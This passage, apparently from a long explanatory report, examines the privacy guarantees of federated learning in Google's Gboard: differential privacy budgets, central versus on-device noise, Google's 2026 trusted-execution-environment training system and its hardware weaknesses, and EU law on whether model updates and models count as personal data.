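| Portuguese, Portugal (2023) | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 |
| Spanish, Spain (2023) | 4.21 million | 6,500 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.37 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | 16.6 million | over 12,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.0144 | 0.994 |

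At 6,500 phones per round, training in Portugal goes through the whole population in about 128 rounds, so the same phones have to take part again. Brazil has twenty times as many phones, so Google could nearly double the size of each round and still use no phone more than twice. As a result, Portuguese users got a much weaker privacy guarantee than Brazilian users for the same feature. With a later version of the algorithm, another model for Portugal reached a lower *ε* of 8.19 with 6,000 phones per round.

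In live tests, Xu and colleagues found that the private models for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English performed about as well as their non-private predecessors. Users picked the US English model's suggestions 0.3 to 0.4% less often, but the model's predictions were slightly more accurate. In five European markets where the older system only counted word sequences, users picked the new models' suggestions 3 to 8% more often. Training the models on public web text first reduced the amount of private training needed, by about 1,000 rounds in one test.

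### Reading a large epsilon

If we ignore the tiny allowance *δ*, a finished model can change an attacker's odds that a certain phone contributed by at most a factor of e^*ε*. At *ε* = 0.994 the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who started out 50% sure could become at most 73% sure. At *ε* = 13.69 the factor is about 880,000, and the same attacker could become 99.9999% sure.

Critics therefore regard large budgets as close to meaningless. According to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to 1 safe, and the protection from any positive *ε* still needs to be checked by experiment. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) gives a theoretical success rate above 99% for membership inference when *ε* exceeds 7. Cummings and colleagues wrote that many large deployments had ended up with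 settings that provide "little if any meaningful privacy". Google's researchers call an *ε* of 1 strong and an *ε* of 10 reasonable, and the model for Portugal did not meet even the looser standard.

But the factor of 880,000 exaggerates the danger, because it describes an extremely rare result. For bell-curve noise, *ρ* gives a fuller picture. The Portugal model's *ρ* of 1.86 corresponds to two bell curves 1.93 standard deviations apart. An attacker starting from even odds could guess which curve a result came from at most 83% of the time, and evidence as strong as 880,000 to 1 would turn up in fewer than one training run in a billion. For the Brazilian model, the curves are 0.17 standard deviations apart and the limit is 53%. The Portugal model therefore limits what an attacker can learn, but still allows a fairly reliable guess.

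The 83% figure is a worst case, in which the attacker knows the data on every other phone, sees the model after every round and targets a phone whose updates are as large and as revealing as the rules allow. Real attackers know less, and Xu and Zhang cite research in which testers attacked models trained with differential privacy and found less leakage than the formal limits permit. Kairouz and colleagues add that a large *ε* is much better in practice than none.

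Such tests can support a weak guarantee but cannot replace a strong one. A successful attack proves that the model leaks at least that much, but Cummings and colleagues caution that a failed attack does not show how the model would fare against a different one. The mathematical guarantee for the Brazilian model is enough without any test, whereas confidence in the model for Portugal depends partly on nobody having a much better attack.

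Each published figure covers only a single training run. It excludes the privacy loss from trying out different settings and choosing which version to launch, and it does not cover the public web text used at the start of training. Users in Portugal could contribute to a second model, which reranks candidate words as they type and had a *ρ* of 0.99. A phone that took part in training both models as often as allowed had a combined *ρ* of 2.85. That exceeds the 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census, which Google's researchers cited as a comparison for their individual models.

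Within a training run, however, the guarantee covers every intermediate model that Google sends to phones as well as the final one. A participant who compares two successive models, as in the November 2026 experiment, therefore sees only noisy changes. Other people's phones also cannot weaken the guarantee by not following the training protocol.

### Who adds the noise

In all the Gboard models above, the server adds the noise. This arrangement, called central differential privacy, protects people from anyone who has only the models, but not from the server. The server sees the sum before it adds the noise, and without secure aggregation it also sees each phone's update. A model trained without the noise would look much like any other, and phone owners had no way to check whether the server had added it. The published *ε* is proved for the algorithm, so phone owners had to trust Google's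 promise that its server ran that algorithm.

Xu and colleagues combined DP-FTRL with secure aggregation to train models for US English and for Spanish in Spain. The server received only the sum of the devices' updates, but people still had to trust it to add the noise. Training was also notably slower, because large rounds take longer to aggregate securely.

In the alternative, distributed differential privacy, the phones add the noise. Independent noise from many phones accumulates, so each needs to add only a little. For the noise in a sum over 6,500 phones to have a standard deviation of 7, each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 / √6,500, or about 0.09. That is far too little to hide an update of length 1, so the phones send their updates through secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the noisy total.

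Google used this method for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses how much text someone wants to select and extends the selection. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes it as the first federated system to give all user data a formal guarantee before an honest-but-curious server sees it. To keep the model accurate, the engineers used so little noise that *ε* was "in the hundreds". At an *ε* of 100, e^*ε* is about 10⁴³, so the formal guarantee rules out nothing of practical interest. The evidence that the noise reduced memorization comes instead from a canary test, in which it more than doubled the measure of how well the model hid planted sequences.

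The noise is hard to strengthen because phones cannot easily use either of the techniques that provide more privacy from a small amount of noise. Phones cannot be sampled at random, and DP-FTRL requires a record of earlier noise so that it can be subtracted later. A server can keep that record, but a phone that contributes once and disconnects cannot. Daly and colleagues concluded in their 2024 review that a notable gap in performance remained between adding noise on phones and adding it on a server.

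Adding noise on phones also does not protect against a malicious server. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledged that such a server could interfere with the key exchange or fill a round with fake phones that add no noise. If 6,499 of 6,500 participants were fake and sent zeros, the sum would be the real phone's update plus noise of 0.09.

Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. The system still relied on a trusted server to add the noise. In 2026, Daly and colleagues described a replacement whose guarantees outsiders can check.

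## Google's 2026 system: encrypted raw data leaves the phone

The system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 gives up on-device training, the best-known feature of federated learning, in exchange for guarantees that outsiders can check. Each phone encrypts its training data, which for a keyboard is text that its owner typed, and uploads it. Google's servers then train on the data inside trusted execution environments, where Google itself should be unable to read it.

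### The 2024 redefinition

Google's researchers changed the definition of federated learning two years before they described this system. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues gave three reasons for no longer requiring raw data to stay in local storage. The models that companies wanted to train were too large for phones, whose memory, processors and connections limited federated training to roughly 10 to 20 million weights. Neither users nor auditors could verify what the server did. Training across phones that constantly come and go was "often possible but seldom easy".

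The review replaced the rule about location with four privacy principles, which Google researchers first set out in 2021. Users should be able to see and control how a company uses their data, released results should be anonymous, and outsiders should be able to verify the company's privacy claims. The fourth principle is data minimization, which the review defines as reducing the information that any actor can access at every point in the system.

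Keeping data on the phone can meet that definition, and so can encrypting it on a server. The review's goal for 2025 onwards was data held "on device or cloud", with access verifiably limited to specific programs and either short-lived or immediately revocable. Yet the review also gave sending focused updates "rather than raw data" as an example of minimization.

### The path of an upload

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's administrators and operating system cannot read it. Google uses AMD's and Intel's versions, called SEV-SNP and TDX. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the first software that starts in the protected area, and each layer of software then fingerprints the next. The chip signs a record of these fingerprints, called an attestation, with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Anyone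 who receives the attestation can compare it with the fingerprints of published programs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that the technology lets one party run the chip while another secures it.

An upload goes through six steps:

1. Google's engineers write a training program and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list in which anyone can detect the removal or alteration of an old entry. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log.
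2. The phone fetches a public key that comes from Google's key service, a group of protected machines that hold the matching private keys in memory. It checks the service's attestation and checks that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data with a one-time key, encrypts that key with the service's public key, and binds the policy to the package so that nobody can substitute a looser one later. It uploads the package and has no further part in the training.
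4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the program on a protected machine. The key service checks this machine's attestation and releases decryption keys only if it matches the policy. The machine can share work with others after checking them in the same way.
5. The program trains the model with clipping and DP-FTRL noise, and it releases only noisy models to Google.
6. The private keys expire and the key service deletes them, which makes the stored uploads unreadable.

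A crash during training could weaken privacy if it let Google restart the program from an early round. The program would add fresh noise to results it had already released, and Google could average the two versions to cancel some of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records each release. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 can resume from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205, but not from any earlier round. Restarting the key service to erase the record would also erase the decryption keys.

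The new design prevents several of the attacks described earlier. The server never receives updates, so it cannot apply gradient inversion to them. Phones do not get the intermediate models, so a participant cannot compare successive rounds as the attacker did in the November 2026 experiment. Google also gains nothing by adding fake phones, because the program adds the full amount of noise itself, however many of the other uploads are fake.

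Google can still keep some of its methods secret. A program may load a proprietary step that prepares each person's text, as long as the step handles one person at a time and keeps nothing in memory between people. The clipping and noise that follow limit each person's influence on the model, whatever the secret step does.

### Results for two Gboard models

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one on a Japanese and an English language model.

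| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones | 17.8 million uploads |
| Japanese model: time | 38 days, including training | About 6 days of collection, then training |
| English model: privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Of the 27 million available phones that never contributed to the old Japanese model, 20.5 million never received a task from the server. The other 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for example because the owner unplugged the phone. The old system also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones in the new system rarely failed to finish. Most available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

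Both Japanese models trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million contributions per model. In the old system, these came from 8.5 million phones, an average of 2.3 per phone. In the new one, the program could use every upload once and needed to use only about 1.7 million of them a second time.

Spreading the turns evenly also reduces the noise that a given privacy budget requires. For an English model, the program had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds before it had to reuse any. Over 5,000 rounds, it used no upload more than three times. In the old system, a phone could have taken part up to eight times over that many rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between turns. The old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach a budget of 0.232, compared with 5.16 for the new one.

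The zCDP budget is the same measure as the *ρ* of Gboard's earlier models, and smaller values are stricter. At 0.641, an attacker starting from even odds could correctly guess whether a phone took part at most 71% of the time, and at 0.215, at most 63%. Google tested the new English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which users modified Gboard's suggestions did not change measurably.

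A budget of 0.215 is not especially small for Google, which had already trained a Brazilian Portuguese model at 0.0144. The main advance is that outsiders can now check the figure. In an example policy from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if its budget would exceed 0.58.

### Access or location

Google argues that nobody can read the data phones upload to the new system. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) made the same argument about an earlier use of the infrastructure in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Some users of Google's Recorder app had agreed to help improve it, and their phones uploaded encrypted transcripts of recordings. A language model in protected hardware sorted the transcripts by topic, and Google received only noisy counts. Lagzdin and Ramage wrote that no human could access data from individual devices and that Google could run no other analysis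 on that data.

The 2026 system is a clear improvement, by the engineering standard of minimization, on the Gboard of 2017, whose server received each phone's update in readable form. It also enforces the purpose of the collection, because Google must name the permitted programs before the phone uploads anything.

Researchers outside Google have also argued that companies should have to prove they add noise. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that noise makes models worse, so a company has a reason to add less than it claims. They cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with its protection switched off.

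The case against the new system is that Google now collects raw typed text in a central store, which the original design avoided. Encryption makes that store harder to read but doesn't reduce the amount of data in it. Someone who broke the old system's protection would get model updates and might recover some of the words from them, while breaking the new system's protection could expose the text itself, from millions of people at once.

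Much of the criticism of this approach concerns messaging apps that send chats to protected servers for AI features, but parts of it also apply to keyboards. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device, but question whether protected servers solve the problem for the rest. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a security writer known as dkg argues that the baseline for privacy is to compute locally, and that protected cloud computing is unreliable, especially against an adversary as powerful as the company that runs it.

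Both sides can accept that the text is unreadable while the protection works, so much of the dispute is about how likely the protection is to fail and who could make it fail. Whether a company needs to process the data at all is a separate question under European law.

### Hardware in the operator's hands

Google's design treats Google as a possible attacker but does not cover every kind of attack. *Confidential Federated Computations*, the 2024 description of the architecture, excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machines, on the grounds that they are very sophisticated and have no known remedy. It also excludes side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) names the length of an encrypted upload as another side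 channel. Unless phones pad their uploads to a standard size, the length could show roughly how much a person types.

Physical attacks have since become easier. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small, cheap circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory and takes minutes to install. It silently discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data still decrypt correctly.

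The attack interferes with protected machines from both AMD and Intel, the two types that Google uses. On Intel's, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also forge attestations. They attacked the hardware, not Google's service, but the key service releases keys on the basis of attestations. An operator who could forge them might pass off its own program as an approved one. The company that owns the data centre is best placed to install such a board.

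Software around the hardware can fail too. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's protected system for AI features in WhatsApp before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the app's privacy model, all of which Meta fixed. The firm warned that any input the fingerprint does not cover can become a weakness. Google's system accepts such inputs by design, since programs can load settings and proprietary steps while they run. Anyone reviewing a program must therefore check that no possible setting could weaken the noise.

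A third weakness is in the connection to the protected machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can redirect some attested connections to a compromised machine without the user's device detecting it. Meta's system is among those affected. Phones in Google's system do not need a live connection to the key service, because they encrypt to a public key that the attestation covers. This should avoid the problem on the phone's side, but the servers still set up attested connections with each other.

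### Keys that may not expire on time

Deleting expired keys is supposed to limit how long an upload stays readable, but it also limits training time. If keys last 30 days, as in an example from Daly and colleagues, and collection takes six days, the program has 24 days left to produce results.

A trusted execution environment has no reliable clock of its own, so the key service has to take the time from the surrounding system, which Google controls. The service never lets its clock run backwards. Phones refuse new keys if that clock is far behind, because the keys have already expired when they arrive, or far ahead, because they are not yet valid.

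These checks work only until the phone has uploaded its data. After that, the operator could keep the keys alive past their promised expiry by giving the key service old timestamps. Google's researchers describe expiry as a best-effort measure that outsiders cannot verify. Even after the promised expiry, only the programs named in the policy can use the keys to decrypt the data. The delay matters mainly because it gives someone with a hardware attack more time to use it.

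Users can opt out of future training, but *Confidential Federated Computations* lists deleting uploads on request as future work. The system Google described in 2026 does not clearly meet the 2024 review's goal that users can revoke access immediately or that access ends within a short time.

### Code that someone has to read

Google's operators cannot read the uploads, but they can see which ones the program uses in each round. The published budgets already allow for this. If the system hid the selection, the same noise would give a stronger guarantee, as random sampling does in data centres. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding it by shuffling the uploads or fetching more than the program needs.

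Operators can also influence which uploads go into a computation, and Cheu and colleagues show how they could use this to exploit a badly written program. Suppose a program counts how many people's data fall into each of several categories, and bases the amount of noise it adds on the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Alice's encrypted upload falls either into "normal" alone or into both "normal" and "embarrassing". The operator combines it with 82 fake uploads that have one category and 17 that have two.

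If the program sorts these 100 uploads by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd. The percentile is 1 if she has one category and 2 if she has two, which reveals her secret. Hiding the percentile would not be enough, because the operator knows all the other inputs and could estimate the amount of noise from the result. A casual reader of the program would probably miss this flaw. Google's program avoids it by also choosing the percentile with differential privacy.

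The guarantee depends on people reading the log. A phone checks that Google has signed and published the policy, but it cannot judge whether the program protects users. If Google published a program with too little noise, phones would accept it until somebody noticed. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that any subversion "would be discoverable by third parties", but it will be discovered only if competent third parties look. The design lets phones require a second signature, for example from an independent auditor. According to *Confidential Federated Computations*, the production system did not yet use this option.

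The log also covers only what happens on the server. Google has published the phone's part of the code, but the apps that contain it may be proprietary, and outsiders may be unable to rebuild them to check that they match the published code. If an app sent a second, unprotected copy of the text elsewhere, the log would not show it. Users of the old system had to trust the app in the same way.

### Apple, Meta and a middle way

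Apple and Meta also use protected servers, but mainly to run finished models rather than train them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing handle requests too demanding for a phone. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Meta's version, which runs on AMD's protected processors and Nvidia's protected graphics chips.

*Confidential Federated Computations* reports that Apple and Meta have kept more of the work on the phone for federated training. Apple encrypts updates with keys that last for one round, combines the updates in memory and applies differential privacy, but it has not published the code for combining them or for applying differential privacy. In Meta's Papaya system, each phone computes an update whenever it is ready and sends it to protected machines that add the updates together, but outsiders cannot verify the server. These descriptions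 come from a competitor and date from 2024 and 2025.

Papaya shows that a company can use protected hardware without collecting raw data. Google's architecture would also allow phones to compute the updates while a public program on the server clips them and adds noise. The raw text would stay on the phones, and outsiders could check the noise just as well. However, phones would again have to be online in the right rounds, which is why training for the old Japanese model missed three quarters of the available phones.

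The other argument for moving raw data to servers is that servers can train much larger models, but Google has not yet shown this in practice. The largest model Daly and colleagues had trained in the new system had 10 million weights, a size their 2024 review considered feasible on phones. They trained on as few as 14 machines, none with graphics processors, and expect to need such processors for much larger models.

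Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside protected ordinary processors took 8 to 9.2 times as long as standard private training on graphics processors. Only the most recent graphics chips offer full protection at an acceptable speed. Google's Recorder system already runs a model with 4 billion weights inside protected hardware, but only to classify text, which takes far less computation than training. So far, collecting the text has given Google wider coverage, faster training and a smaller privacy budget, but only for models that could probably have been trained on phones.

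## Are updates and models personal data? The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion

The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data, so the first legal question about a federated learning server is whether the model updates it receives are personal data. If they are, adding an update to a total and deleting it a second later still counts as processing. Whoever runs the server then needs a legal basis, must tell people what happens to their data, and must meet the regulation's other duties, including data minimization.

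Data protection law clearly applies to the training that happens on the phone, because the typed text used there is personal data. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), notes that decentralizing the work does not exempt providers from that law. It is harder to decide whether the output of that training, a list of numbers with no names attached, is also personal data.

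### The Board's test for models

The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, addressed a closely related question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's authority had asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the national authorities had no common position.

The European Data Protection Board left national authorities to decide, case by case, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The best argument that it is anonymous is that it contains no records to look someone up in, and that most models exist to make predictions about people who were not in the training data. The Board replied that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that researchers have extracted such data from some models with realistic means. Information can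 relate to a person even if it takes software to read it, and even if the output is partly wrong.

A speech generator tuned to imitate one person's voice can't be anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce information about that person. For a model without such a purpose to count as anonymous, the Board requires an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

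The Board took the term "insignificant" from the Court of Justice of the EU, which sets no numerical threshold for it. The Court treats a risk of identification as insignificant if the law prohibits the identification or if it is impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

The test must also hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. Suppose an attack recovers private text from one phone in a thousand. A training round with 6,500 phones would expose six or seven people, and the model would fail the test even though 99.9% of users were safe.

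### Which attacks count

Authorities must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. According to the Board, those means depend on the training data and method, the setting in which the developer releases the model, the extra information an attacker might have, the time and cost of getting that information, and the available technology and how it is developing.

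Because of the last factor, a model's status can change while its weights stay the same. Before the November 2026 experiment on language models, a developer might have argued that nobody could recover exact sentences from an average over 2,000 tokens. That argument no longer works for the kinds of model tested.

The Board also requires authorities to consider direct access to the model. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing telephone numbers does not protect against someone who has the model's weights, and anyone whose phone has a built-in keyboard model has that model's weights. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can access than for a public one. By this standard, Gboard's models are public, while a model that only two hospitals can access is closer to an internal one.

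### What a developer must be able to show

The developer has to demonstrate anonymity. The Board suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose its data sources, whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data, and whether its training method discourages memorization. The Board calls privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy crucial. Authorities should also check, for instance through audits and code reviews, that the developer built the model as designed.

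The Board's list also includes testing against attacks such as membership inference, regurgitation of training text and reconstruction. The Board warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. No single item on the list settles whether a model is personal data.

Ideally the developer's file contains:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary, and the advice of the data protection officer;
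- the threat model, meaning which attackers the developer considered, and the measures it took against them at each stage;
- the ratio of training data to model parameters and its effect on the model;
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

If an authority cannot confirm from this material that the anonymization worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2). A company whose only evidence is that the data never left the phones could therefore be in breach even if its model reveals no personal data.

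Developers have a strong incentive to show that their models are anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its use. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may affect later use too, and another company that deploys the model should check where the training data came from.

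### From models to updates

The Board wrote its test for models, so applying it to the messages in a federated system is an interpretation, though a small one. The opinion covers models that are due for further training, and in federated averaging each phone produces such a model by training a copy of the shared one on its owner's data. A server that receives only the change in the weights can add it to the shared weights to get the phone's trained model.

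The EDPS and AEPD wrote in a June 2025 report that nobody should assume that the data clients exchange, or the resulting models, are anonymous. When designing each system, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, must assess whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the gradients or weights. The assessment must cover the local models as well as the final one. The report carries less weight than the Board's opinion because it is explicitly not an EDPS policy position.

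The same report describes reconstruction as impossible in most cases. Under the Board's test, this does not count in favour of anonymity, because an attack that works on a fraction of the training data exposes the people in that fraction.

If one phone sends the server a readable update to a language model, the Board's test points clearly to the update being personal data. The server can recover many of the words the user typed, and people often type names and addresses. The server may also know which device sent the update.

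An update computed from one photograph for a large image network is harder to classify. The attacks by Valadi and colleagues mostly failed on such networks, but a developer would have to show that the risk, including that of membership inference, is insignificant for everyone. It is also debatable whether sending out manipulated models from the server is a means "reasonably likely to be used". A company could argue that it is not, because it would be illegal. If the law it would break is the GDPR, though, the argument is circular, because the GDPR prohibits the manipulation only if the data are personal.

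Whether a securely aggregated sum is personal data depends mostly on the size of the group. If a few organisations exchange updates after training on a few dozen short texts, the sum is very probably personal data. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues can recover sentences from such sums in minutes, which is not a disproportionate effort.

A sum of updates from thousands of phones is much safer, since few real attackers would have the candidate updates that Ngo and colleagues gave their server. Unusual people are still at risk, however. For example, a large group hides who typed a rare surname, but the name itself can still identify the person who has it.

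**A finished model.** When a keyboard model suggests a stranger's address, someone has unintentionally obtained personal data by querying it. Differential privacy answers the Board's concerns better than attack tests do, because it limits what any possible attack on the model can reveal about any phone's data. The Board sets no maximum for the privacy budget, so an authority might accept Gboard's Brazilian model on its mathematical guarantee alone but ask for attack tests on the model for Portugal, which has a much weaker guarantee.

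Even a small privacy budget leaves a gap, because Gboard's guarantee protects the owner of a phone, while the GDPR protects anyone the data are about. If ten people regularly type a friend's new address, the friend's data are on ten phones, and the guarantee for all ten together has an epsilon about ten times as large. A developer who wants to claim that a text model is anonymous would have to account for people like the friend, who may never have used the keyboard.

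### Personal for one party, anonymous for another

The Board's test depends on what the developer or another person could do. In September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, the Court of Justice ruled on the separate question of whether the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands but not in another's.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation. It replaced their identities with random codes and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link a code to a person. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The EDPS agreed with them, and the SRB went to court, arguing that what Deloitte received was not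 personal data.

The Court held that pseudonymized data, which can be linked to a person only with separate information such as a key, are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". They may be anonymous for a recipient like Deloitte if it cannot undo the protection during any processing under its control, and if the protection actually prevents it from identifying people, including by cross-checking with other information.

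But this argument did not clear the SRB of breaching its duty to inform, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view at the moment of collection, when it could identify everyone. The Court added that if the holder passes the data on to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with them.

The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), on the Data Protection Report blog, explains that it applies equally to the GDPR because the two laws define personal data in essentially identical terms. The case went back to the lower court, where the parties withdrew it in December 2025. *It's nothing personal* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the judgment remains binding and that a model's ability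 to memorize training data may affect whether people are identifiable in practice.

The judgment is most useful to federated server operators for the masked updates in secure aggregation. An independent company that runs only the server could argue that these updates are not personal data for it, much as the comments might not have been for Deloitte. It would still need to assess separately whether the sum of the updates is personal data.

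The argument is weaker when one company provides both the server and the app on the phones, as Google does. Such a company chooses what the phones compute and could change the app to remove the masks, so it may not meet the Court's first condition. It also resembles the SRB more than it does Deloitte, because its direct relationship with users gives rise to the duty to inform them.

The ruling offers little help with updates from which personal data can be read. In the SRB's case the identifying information sat in a separate database, so withholding that database from Deloitte could prevent it from identifying people. An update to a language model may itself contain names, which remain after the sender's identifier is removed. A coordinator working for several banks has a further problem because the banks may share customers. Even if the coordinator cannot recognise anyone in an average of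 the banks' updates, a bank that receives it might, and the coordinator would then be sending personal data.

Google's 2026 system is a harder case. Google says it cannot read the encrypted uploads, but it owns the machines that decrypt them and so could tamper with the hardware. The judgment does not settle whether a large company is reasonably likely to attack its own servers, which is a question of fact.

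### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. One change would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

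The second half of this rule is hard to reconcile with what the Court said about passing data on. It would have let the banks' coordinator treat averages as anonymous even when the banks receiving them could recognise their customers.

In their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the Board and the EDPS "strongly urge" lawmakers not to adopt the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They argue that it departs from the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, though they support the package's general aim of simplifying the rules.

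The EU's member states then dropped the change from their version. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the position would also open personal data to AI training, and expects it to cause argument.

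The next stage is negotiation with the European Parliament and the Commission. The standards for pseudonymization could matter a good deal to federated systems, depending on whether masking or encrypting updates counts as making the data anonymous for the server.

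## Does federated learning satisfy the legal duty? The 2025 report of two European authorities

Data minimization applies to federated training from the start, because the text or records that a client trains on are usually personal data, whether or not a given update is. In their June 2025 report, the EDPS and AEPD wrote that federated learning "may contribute to implementing the principle of data minimisation", because clients send model parameters instead of whole datasets. They qualify this in a footnote, noting that clients still have to process personal data and that the method has no influence on how much training data they use locally.

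The report's summary and conclusion are less cautious and describe the method as one that "aligns with" data minimization. The footnote is more reliable, because a keyboard company that trains on 400 sentences from each of a million phones uses 400 million sentences, whether the computation runs on the phones or in a data centre.

### The benefits that the authorities recognise

The clearest gains are in security and control. Without a central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. An organisation that keeps its records on its own systems can also control who has access to them, which makes unlawful reuse harder. Attacks on updates don't remove either gain, because reconstructing examples from one round of training yields far less data than copying a database.

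The authorities' reasoning about the absence of a central store applies to the classical method of federated learning. Google's 2026 system holds encrypted text from millions of phones on its servers, so its protection against a breach depends on keys and hardware. A company that uses such a system cannot simply rely on that reasoning.

Two other benefits are more debatable. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess high-risk processing in advance, including whether it is proportionate to its purpose. The EDPS and AEPD expect federated learning to improve the result of that assessment for sensitive data such as health records. They also expect it to simplify consent, since people can ideally verify what happens to data on their own devices. Simpler consent is still mostly an aspiration for phones, given how much effort Gboard's users needed to inspect the training program.

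### Local training is still processing

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including using them, so the term covers a phone that trains on its owner's messages overnight. In a 2018 case about the operator of a Facebook fan page, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can share responsibility for processing without having access to the data. A company that never sees the messages may therefore still share responsibility for the training. It writes the training program and decides what the model is for, which is a much larger role than the fan page operator had.

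The company therefore needs a legal basis for the local training, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. It must also tell people about the training, limit the data used and secure them on the device. The EDPS and AEPD add that organisations should warn people that someone could reconstruct personal data from the updates or the model. A notice that reads only "your data never leave your phone" would omit this risk.

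EU law also protects the device itself. EDRi's *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance* explains that the ePrivacy rules, which are separate from the GDPR, cover access to information stored on people's devices or generated by them. A company that has phones compute updates from stored text and send them back may therefore need permission for the access as well as a legal basis for the training.

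### The necessity test, step by step

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and applying it to a model requires six decisions. The table shows them for a next-word keyboard model. The last two fall mainly under other paragraphs of Article 5, but a regulator would look at all six together.

| Step | Question for the keyboard company | What federated learning changes |
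|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What should the model do, and how well? | Nothing about the choice, but other uses of the data become harder |
| Need | Would public, synthetic or volunteered text be enough? | Nothing |
| Fields | Which text, from which apps, with what context? | Nothing |
| People | How many phones? | Nothing directly |
| Time | How long does each copy last? | Removes the central copy; the phone still keeps one |
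| Access | Who can read the text and the updates? | A great deal, and more with secure aggregation |

At the second step, the company has to look for less intrusive ways of reaching the same result. Google has used one with Gboard. In one test, training the models on public web text first saved about 1,000 rounds of private training, or 6.5 million contributions at the usual 6,500 phones per round. Public web text can contain personal data too, so this approach has privacy risks of its own, but a company that skipped it would struggle to argue that all its private training was necessary.

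Choosing the fields means deciding, for example, whether the model needs whole messages or only the last few words, and whether it needs text from banking apps at all. Staab and colleagues distinguish reducing the fields from collecting fewer people's records. They class federated learning separately, as a transformation, which changes the form in which data reach the collector. Removing irrelevant fields serves the legal duty, and they point out that it also makes training with differential privacy work better.

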